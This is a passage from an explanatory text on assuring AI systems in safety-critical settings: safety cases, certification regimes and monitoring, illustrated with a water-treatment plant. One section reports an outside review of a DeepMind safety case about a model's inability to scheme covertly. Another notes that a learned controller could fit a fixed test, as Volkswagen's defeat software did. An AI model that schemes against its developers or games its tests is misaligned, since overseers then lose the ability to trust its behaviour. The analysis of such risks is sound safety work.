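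The 60% would not carry over to the real plant, where danger is much rarer. With the single-sensor alarm, the same operator would override about 260 safe settings a year and stop a dangerous one about every 17 months. With two sensors, the operator would override fewer than three safe settings a year. Even the 75% is probably optimistic, because people in a simulator expect trouble.

### Judgement or blame

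People can respond to events that nobody designed the controller to handle. An operator who hears that a tanker of pesticide has overturned upstream can shut the plant's intake. An identifiable person can also explain a decision to residents and answer for it. Sánchez contrasts this with AI, where accountability is spread across developers, deployers and users.

The opposing view is that a nominal overseer mainly takes the blame for a system that nobody could have supervised well. Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide. Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that a prosecutor had earlier decided that Uber was not criminally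 liable. Yet Uber had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

The Tempe crash only partly supports this view, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death, and the NTSB also faulted Uber and the state of Arizona. It would support the view better if the operator had been watching the road but could not have seen the pedestrian before the alert. Blaming her would then have been plainly unfair, because she would have had a fifth of a second to act.

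Human judgement improves safety when the person has enough time, recent practice, authority to act and information from a source other than the AI. An operator deciding whether to reopen the outlet can have all four, but one who must approve 288 doses a day using the same muddiness reading as the controller lacks time and independent information. Requiring that approval records who signed off but adds hardly any protection. The company should leave those doses to automatic safeguards and hold the manager who chose this arrangement responsible for it.

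## Writing and reviewing a safety case

A manager who leaves chlorine doses to automatic safeguards should be able to explain why that is safe enough. The water company now has a hazard log, test results, a red-team report and maintenance records, but it still has to explain how they support the figure of one dangerous dose in 10,000 years. Engineers set out that reasoning in a safety case, so that someone else can check it step by step.

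### The parts of a case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the limiter lets through at most one dangerous setting in 1,000". Evidence is a fact that supports the claim, such as a test record, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. A case also has a context, meaning the use and conditions it covers. A claim left unsupported is an assumption.

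Authors should also record their remaining doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log of several dangerous settings that the limiter passed last month. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. If testers had fed the limiter the same setting 3,000 times, the claim about the limiter might still be true, but the test would be weak evidence for it.

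*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave safety cases their present structure, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. They also devised ways to draw a case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval.

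### A short case for the water plant

Suppose the company has given the limiter its own muddiness sensor and tests the analyser every month. The safety case's top claim could be that the plant sends a dangerous dose to the town no more than once in 10,000 years. The context restricts this claim to the current version of the controller, a muddiness of up to 80 units and a flow of up to 900 cubic metres an hour. Engineers have not verified the backup's doses for muddier water, and at much higher flows the outlet valve would close too late.

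The argument is that a dangerous dose reaches the town only if the controller proposes it, the limiter lets it through and the analyser misses it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The controller proposes at most one dangerous setting a year | Three years of proposals on live data, none of them dangerous | Only five severe storms occurred in that time |
| At most 0.1% of those settings have a cause that also blinds the limiter | Separate sensors, and an engineer's review of their wiring and power | Such an event would occur about once in 1,000 years, so no test could confirm the figure |
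| The limiter otherwise lets through at most one in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated demands without a failure | Engineers invented the demands |
| The analyser misses at most one in 120 | Repair records showing one hidden fault in five years, and monthly tests | The monthly test may not find every fault |

If all four claims hold, the expected rate is

1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) × 1/120 ≈ 0.000017 a year

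or about once in 60,000 years, six times better than the target.

This result depends on the monthly test, which may not find enough of the hidden faults. If the test finds only 80% of them and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years, the analyser misses about one dangerous dose in five. The plant would then deliver a dangerous dose about once every 2,400 years, four times as often as the target allows. To meet the target, the test has to find about 96% of hidden faults. The company could check this by planting faults in a spare analyser. To be 95% confident that the test is good enough, it would have to plant about 75 realistic faults and find them all.

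The top claim also leaves out two dangers. A plant that never opened its outlet would satisfy the claim while leaving the town without water, so the company needs another claim about supply. The figure of one dangerous setting a year does not account for attacks, so the red team's results belong under a separate claim about attacks.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The only evidence about the controller is its past behaviour. A reviewer would also want to know how the supplier chose the training data and whether the tests were hard enough. York's method for this part of a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages with the example of a self-driving car detecting stop signs. At each stage, engineers fill in the blanks of a template argument.

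1. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and set requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames.
2. They turn these requirements into measures that suit a learned model. Here the detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. It must reach that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.
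3. They show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses images from Germany, so the team has to remove those with signs that British roads don't have. It also adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain.
4. Developers train candidate models, record the reason for each design choice and select a model using test data they have kept out of training.
5. Testers who are independent of the developers try the model on data it has never met. They deliberately include hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.
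6. Engineers install the model on the car's own computer and test it again. In the example this computer needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate. They also plan how to detect conditions outside those the case covers.

The third stage is demanding because the conditions in the example can combine in up to 1,728 ways, and the team is supposed to have images of every combination that could occur. At the water plant, this stage would immediately show how few training examples come from storms.

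A weakness of the second stage is that an average score can hide clustered errors. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes almost six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera taking 30 frames a second gives the detector about 170 chances to detect a sign. Scattered misses hardly matter, but if a branch covers half the sign, the detector might miss it in all 170 frames and still have a good average over thousands of other signs.

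AMLAS also assumes that the earlier hazard analysis set the right requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer system for which this assumption was wrong. During deployment, its engineers found a hazard they had missed during design, in which the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the diseased tissue. They had to revise the hazard analysis.

Engineers have applied the method to systems including a sepsis treatment adviser, emergency braking for pedestrians and a wildfire alarm. It mainly suits models trained on labelled examples, so it would fit the water controller better than a language model in the control room. According to Paterson and colleagues, how to set precise safety measures for a model and how to justify its data are still open questions.

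### UL 4600

While AMLAS covers one learned component, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), an American standard better known as UL 4600, covers a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It gives safety case writers long lists of topics to consider, from maintenance to the supply chain. The lists make it harder to forget a topic, but the scope text on GlobalSpec describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

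The standard sets no pass mark for safety, as The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* explains. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that a product counts as safe if its risk is acceptable by the safety case's own definition, which leaves the definition to whoever writes the case. One maker could aim to match the average driver and another to match a careful one, and both could write a conforming case. One advantage of this approach is that the maker has to put its definition in writing, where a regulator can object to it.

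ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor for every safety case, but the assessor may be one of the maker's own employees. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. A complete and traceable case could therefore pass the independent check even if one of its arguments is poor.

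### How a reviewer attacks a case

A reviewer should test the argument by trying to show that the plant is unsafe. One way is to ask, for each step, what else has to be true for it to work. The water company treats the limiter as reliable because it blocks every setting outside its bounds. This assumes that chemists chose the right bounds, an assumption the case does not mention. If the bounds are wrong, a limiter that works perfectly will pass dangerous doses.

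Some evidence is sound but barely supports the claim. Reviewers can check for this by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the company claims that the controller handles every storm correctly, and its evidence is five storms without an error. A controller that mishandled one storm in ten would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of handling all five correctly, so the evidence is only 1.7 times as likely if the claim is true. After 30 storms without an error, the ratio would be about 24.

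Reviewers also look for arguments that seem separate but depend on the same thing. The company might support its claim about the limiter with 3,000 simulated demands and an expert's opinion. If the expert formed that opinion by studying the simulation, a mistake in the simulated river would undermine both.

Omitted evidence is the hardest to find, so the reviewer should ask for failed tests, abandoned trials and near misses at similar plants. A limiter that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass the 3,000-demand test only 5% of the time, but if the supplier ran the test ten times, it would have a 40% chance of at least one pass. A case that reported only that pass would be accurate but badly misleading. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, the best argument that the system is unsafe, and check whether there is evidence to answer it.

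### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied several of these techniques to a published case. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and later wrote three counter-cases.

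They found that the published case lacked three things that engineers in older safety-critical industries would normally provide.

| Missing item | Why a reviewer needs it | Equivalent at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical target for reducing risk | To judge how much evidence is enough | One dangerous dose in 10,000 years |
| A recognised criticality level | To judge how rigorous the work must be | An IEC 61508 integrity level for the limiter |
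| A summary of the risk that remains after safeguards | To compare with the target | One dangerous dose in 60,000 years, if the monthly test finds every fault |

The case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of about $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether the system under review was the model alone or the model with its tools and safeguards. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The reviewers cited two failures of ordinary software, the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading losses, as evidence against DeepMind's assumption that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

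These findings concern a published document, and DeepMind may have had the missing analyses but not published them. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not establish whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, but they applied the standard for a deployment decision. They praised the clarity of the argument and considered the gaps typical of the field.

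Reviews like this do not have to be long to be useful. The reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, raised many of their concerns in their first separate readings. Two members of the team also weighed the evidence formally, much as in the storm example. They found that this helped them think, but the results were not directly useful.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They may also come to treat the finished safety case as the goal. Both happened with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was escaped fuel reaching a hot pipe.

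The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from a hot pipe, and did not tell its customer how many remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated that fire hazard as tolerable. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

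Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the result "paper safety". The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. He also recalled a former railway inspector's complaint to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground.

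Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and he still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. On this view, the fault lay in how the work was done rather than in the method. That explanation is incomplete, because the method depends on authors doubting their own product and needs some way to keep them doubting it. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", keeping them short and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

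### Ways to keep doubt in the case

Independent challenge, which defenders of safety cases usually recommend, helps only if the reviewer reads the case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser who read nothing. The water company should therefore ask its reviewer for a written account of each challenge to the case, including those that failed, and give the reviewer access to the test logs. An auditor who only checked for missing sections would not have questioned the monthly test.

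Another remedy is to write each doubt next to the claim it affects, which makes it harder for authors to forget a weakness. But BAE's engineers had recorded theirs, and the Ministry still approved the case with many hazards open. A company therefore also needs a rule about who may sign. For example, it could forbid approval until someone has resolved each serious doubt or a named director has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

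Engineers can also check the case against what happens in operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how UL 4600 requires makers to do this with measurements from their vehicles. At the water plant, the limiter's record of blocked doses would show whether the controller really proposes only one dangerous setting a year. Few organisations appear to have made this work. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that the proposed tools rarely connect monitoring to compliance evidence, and that few researchers had tried them in realistic operation.

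### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

The evidence that safety cases improve safety is thin. Habli and colleagues found hardly any serious research on whether the money spent on them would do more good elsewhere. The main study of whether safety cases work, a 2017 report for NASA, drew on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Accounts of large projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, amount to "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan and colleagues (2016) also cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Habli and his co-authors work at York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had no obvious reason to understate its benefits.

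This lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Few are public, accidents are rare, and no company wants to pay to build the same system twice, with and without a safety case, so that researchers can compare the two. Most other safety practices haven't passed such a test either. A serious alternative is for regulators to write detailed rules for each kind of product and check that makers follow them. Such rules make inspection easier, but whoever writes them has to know enough about the product.

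Habli and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on how new the system is. A more rigorous argument might change little for familiar software, such as that for an aircraft's wheel brakes, but it might reduce safety incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases would be most useful for learned controllers, for which regulators have few detailed rules. Nobody has tested this. Habli and colleagues propose comparing safety cases with other methods over five years of operation, but they expect such a study to be expensive. They think it more practical for researchers to watch engineers write a case at a real company. At the water plant, such a researcher could record whether writing the case led anyone to change the monthly test.

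## Certification and approval in different sectors

Once the water company has a safety case, someone must decide whether it is good enough for the plant to open. In aviation and nuclear power, this is mainly a regulator's job, but the law sometimes lets a system's maker approve it. The outcome is usually a certificate or a licence, and its value to a buyer depends on what the certifier examined.

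### Four kinds of certificate

| Certificate for | What the certifier examines | Example at the water plant | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | One design | The limiter, certified to an integrity level | Staff install it with the wrong bounds |
| A management system | A company's procedures | The controller supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The controller performs badly in storms |
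| An organisation | Whether a company is fit to do a job | The company's licence to supply water | A new controller is beyond its engineers' knowledge |
| A person | Knowledge and skill | The shift operator's qualification | The operator has never practised with this controller |

AI suppliers often advertise certification of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and review its own work. An outside auditor samples records to check whether staff follow these procedures, normally returning every year and repeating the full audit every three years.

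The standard sets no limit on dangerous doses, and the auditor does not have to test the controller in a storm. A supplier could follow a careful procedure, accept a risk that the town would reject and still keep its certificate. The supplier also chooses which parts of its business the audit covers, so a buyer should check that they include the team that built the controller. The certificate has some value, because a supplier with no procedure for recording changes may not know which version of the controller a plant is running.

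Auditing a manufacturer's procedures may not reveal problems with its products, as a French breast implant scandal showed. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse for years while the company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before France stopped the sales in 2010.

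### How the regimes compare

For any approval, a buyer can ask who decided, on what evidence, for which version and for how long.

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Version | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles, UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | Audit of safety management, safety case, tests | The approved vehicle type | As long as the vehicles conform, with continued monitoring |
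| Medical devices, United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Comparison with an existing device, or direct evidence of safety and effectiveness | The device in the application; significant changes generally need a new review | No expiry date |
| Aircraft | The US or European regulator, partly through the maker's staff | Safety assessments, analysis and tests | The approved design; major changes need approval | Until the regulator suspends or revokes it, or the holder gives it up |
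| Nuclear sites, Britain | Office for Nuclear Regulation | The operator's safety case, inspections | The plant in the safety case; the most significant changes need the regulator's agreement | No fixed term, with a full safety review about every ten years |
| AI that protects a water supply, EU AI Act | The maker | Its own documents and quality system | The version sold; a substantial modification needs a new assessment | No expiry date |
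| The most capable general-purpose models, United States | The federal government | Classified tests | Not public | Not public |

### Self-driving vehicles

UN Regulation 185 will apply to cars, buses and trucks that can do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including those that let the driver look away but may prompt them to take over. A UN forum on vehicle rules voted for it in June 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the legal process takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

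A manufacturer must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority reviews the safety case and audits the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. It must test on tracks and real roads, show that its simulators are credible, fit a data recorder and report on safety after sale. The audit of procedures resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the manufacturer must also provide evidence about the vehicle itself.

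Countries that apply the regulation must recognise each other's approvals. Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the rules on authorities' competence also bind authorities that only receive an approval, and Britain's representative replied that they bind only the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A manufacturer could therefore apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient, and the other countries would generally have to accept the approval.

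Officials have since drafted guidance so that authorities apply the rules in the same way, but much work remains unfinished. Proposals from October 2026, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include more work on how to test whether a safety case is suitable, more consistent audits and an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

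The United States takes part in a parallel agreement whose text has similar technical content but is not binding in a country until that country writes it into law. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The federal road-safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments.

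### Medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants

The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. For most of them, the maker showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. If nothing comparable exists or the risk is high, the maker must supply direct evidence. Viz.ai's stroke-triage software, the first such product, took the route for new kinds of device in 2018. The company compared the software with two specialists on 300 brain scans and used hospital data to show that it alerted doctors sooner. Later makers could then show that their products were equivalent to Viz.ai's.

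Comparing a new device with one already authorised saves time, but over a long series of comparisons, small differences can add up between the new device and the one that had the original evidence. Lee and colleagues, in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. A recall can be as minor as a software correction, but the early recalls suggest that more demanding tests before sale would have revealed some faults. The FDA can also approve certain future changes in advance, so the version in use may differ from the one its reviewers first examined.

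Aviation regulators are adapting their existing certification process to components built with machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into systems that assist people, systems that work in a team with them and more autonomous systems. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules, which cover only the first two groups. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in flight. The usual process can cover the first kind if regulators agree on suitable evidence, but the second is much harder to approve because it changes after the regulator has examined it.

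Nuclear regulators have no separate certificate for AI. In Britain, the operator's safety case for the site must cover any AI that affects safety. The British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles in 2024, under which scrutiny should depend on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The first uses have little to do with running the reactor. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, staff use generative AI to search the plant's documents.

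### Who checks high-risk AI in the EU

If the water controller counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, its supplier may approve it without an outside body. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for approval as follows.

| High-risk use | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Safety components for water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | The maker |
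| Credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, sorting of emergency calls | The maker |
| Recognising people remotely by their faces or other bodily features | An outside body, unless the maker fully applies harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as most medical software | An outside body, under the law for that product |

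A maker that assesses its own system first checks that its quality management system meets the Act. It then compares the technical documents with each legal requirement, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match those documents. Finally, it signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Authorities can demand the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the system goes on sale. A certificate issued by an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

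The maker's judgement would be easier to check if the Act's general wording came with technical standards. A product that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means the authorities have to prove that it does not comply. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, human oversight and risk management.

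The first harmonised standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies that published the standard, overstates the change in announcing that it "changes everything", because the standard covers how a supplier organises its work. The maker of a controller can now use a harmonised standard to show that its procedures comply, but has none for showing that the controller is accurate enough in a storm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace even EN 18286, since the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions do not match the Act's.

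Other standards are further behind. In July 2026, Danish Standards expected drafts on bias and data quality to reach public consultation only in September. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then be left for the next version. The quality standard went through a final vote anyway. If a later one skips the vote, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already reported, and products that followed it would still have the presumption of conformity.

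The lack of standards also affects some makers more than others. Until the relevant standards exist, a maker of face-recognition software must have an outside body do the assessment, while the maker of a water controller may do its own with or without them.

### US testing of general-purpose models

Operators increasingly build tools such as control-room assistants on general-purpose models that other companies trained. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers of the most capable models can give the US government access for up to 30 days before release.

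The order says that it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in the legal journal Lawfare on 13 October. The framework was still unpublished, and Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

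Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) sets out the evidence for calling the arrangement licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Conner argues that developers will hardly treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic, though he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

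Just Security counters that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. Both views can be right, because a developer might decide that complying costs less than a lawsuit. The legal label matters less to an operator than what the tests measure.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the US tests as tests of hacking ability. A model could be of little use to an attacker and still give bad advice about chlorine. The framework also leaves out open-source models, which anyone can download, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (Coleman, 2026), so it would not cover one that a plant runs on its own computers.

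The government also does not publish criteria that operators could use. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but wants public thresholds, a fixed time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal, with only the technical findings kept secret. The administration reportedly told its AI standards centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy also notes that hospitals and banks lost access to Anthropic's models for 19 days without warning. An operator therefore needs its own tests of the finished assistant and a way to work without it.

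### Fixed tests or a reasoned case

Regulators disagree about how far approval should depend on standard tests with pass marks. The co-chair of the UN drafting group said the group's rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). China is basing its national rules on the international text but adding more detailed provisions.

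A fixed test gives every product the same task, so buyers can compare the results, and a maker whose product fails cannot win approval by argument. Others can also repeat the test. American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can buy a car and rerun the published test. This makes self-certification far easier to police than it is when the law requires only an "acceptable" risk.

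Makers can also design a product for the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On American roads, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A learned controller could fit a test without anyone intending it. If the regulator used the same 300 simulated storms every year, suppliers would train their controllers on them, and a perfect score would no longer support the claim that the controller mishandles at most 1% of new storms.

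A case-based review can assess new kinds of system that have no good test yet, and can catch faults that a standard test doesn't cover. For example, a test of the limiter alone would not reveal that it shares a muddiness sensor with the controller, but a competent reviewer of the whole case should ask about the shared sensor.

That depends on having enough competent reviewers. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took nearly 80 working days. If a water regulator spent as long on each of 200 plants, it would need more than 70 full-time reviewers for a year. Plants with the same controller could share much of a safety case, but their rivers and sensors would differ. A regulator with three engineers might check only that each safety case had every section.

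The two approaches work better together. A water regulator could require each new version of a controller to pass a test on new simulated storms that the supplier had not seen. The regulator could also review a safety case for the sensors, backup and staff. Passing the test would be a minimum, and the safety case would have to explain the risks that the test did not cover. This would cost more than either method alone, and the regulator would still need people who could tell whether the simulated storms were realistic.

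### Duplicated work and self-certification

Companies mainly complain that different authorities ask for the same evidence in different forms. A maker of medical software in Europe, for example, has to satisfy both medical-device law and the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment used an estimate that a new quality system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. At the upper figure, the setup cost would be €1,650 per plant for a supplier to 200 water plants and €165,000 per plant for a supplier to two.

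These estimates predate the final Act, and a company that already has a quality system could adapt it for less. The Act also lets makers combine its documents with those that other product laws require. Nobody can yet measure how much duplication remains, because the duties have not begun. Lawmakers have taken the complaint seriously, however. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed EU aviation and machinery laws as well as the AI Act. The UN forum amended roughly 90 older vehicle regulations to fit driverless vehicles.

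Critics of self-certification object that the company judging the risk also profits from the sale. Outsiders might learn how much risk it accepted only after an accident. Requiring outside approval for everything would not fix this quickly. The European Commission cited late designation of assessment bodies as one of the problems when it proposed delaying the AI Act. The breast-implant case also shows that an outside certifier can miss a fraud for years.

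The best-known evidence on delegated approval comes from aviation. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Delegation has long been used, and airline accidents have become much rarer in that time, so it does not always lead to poor certification.

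### What the FAA missed on the 737 MAX

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down in certain conditions. The first design worked only at high speed and could move the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended the program to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted. The new version relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

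The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. An international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the program.

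Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and correct it within seconds. An independent engineer might have challenged that assumption, but with only the old documents would still have been assessing the earlier, weaker version of the system. Foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's findings. After the crashes, EASA did its own review and flight tests before it let the aircraft return to European service in January 2021.

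In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. It also required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and limited delegation for new design features until the agency has reviewed them. A water regulator could adopt the disclosure rule. A supplier that raised the largest dose change the controller may make from 10% to 40% after the assessment would have to report it, and the plant could not switch the controller on until the assessor had examined the new version.

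## Monitoring deployed systems and controlling updates

An assessor approves the water plant's controller for the river and the software as they are at the time. Both will change, so the company has to keep checking whether the reasons for approval still hold. In this continuous risk assessment, staff repeatedly record what the system does, compare it with what the safety case assumed, revise their estimate of the risk, and act if the risk crosses a threshold they set beforehand.

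### The loop at the water plant

CISA and its partners advise operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The log should also identify the AI separately, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. The water company should also record interventions, including every dose the limiter blocks, every closure of the outlet and every operator override of the controller. Without those entries, investigators could not tell whether the controller was free of errors or the safeguards were constantly correcting it.

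Suppose the limiter blocks four dangerous settings in the first year, but the safety case assumed one a year. At that rate, the chance of four or more would be about 2%, so the assumption is probably wrong. If everything else in the safety case is unchanged, four a year would mean a dangerous dose reaching the town about once in 15,000 years instead of once in 60,000. The plant would still meet its target of once in 10,000 years unless the controller proposed more than about six dangerous settings a year.

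The company can turn such calculations into thresholds before the plant opens, when nobody yet has a reason to explain a bad result away.

| Measurement | Assumed at approval | Investigate at | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous settings blocked in 12 months | 1 | 3 | 6: switch to the backup |
| Hidden analyser faults found in 12 months | 1 in five years | 1 | 2: switch to the backup and replace the analyser |
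| Muddiness of the river | Up to 80 units | 70 units | Over 80 units: close the outlet |

The second row is strict because an analyser that actually failed twice a year would miss one dangerous dose in 12, even with monthly tests, and the plant would then not meet its target.

The limiter logs only settings outside its bounds, so it does not record a dangerous dose within them. A falling number of entries could therefore mean that the controller has become safer or that the bounds no longer suit the river. Laboratory tests of the treated water are a useful check because they do not depend on the controller or the limiter.

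Many organisations have not planned what to do when monitoring finds an anomaly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops on monitoring that NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure, what the normal baseline was, and how to respond to an anomaly.

### Inputs, outputs and accuracy

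Drift can show up first in a system's inputs. Banks often measure it with the population stability index, which divides the inputs into ranges and compares the share of readings in each range with the share at approval:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Muddiness of the river | Share at approval | Share this year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 units | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
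| 10 to 40 units | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
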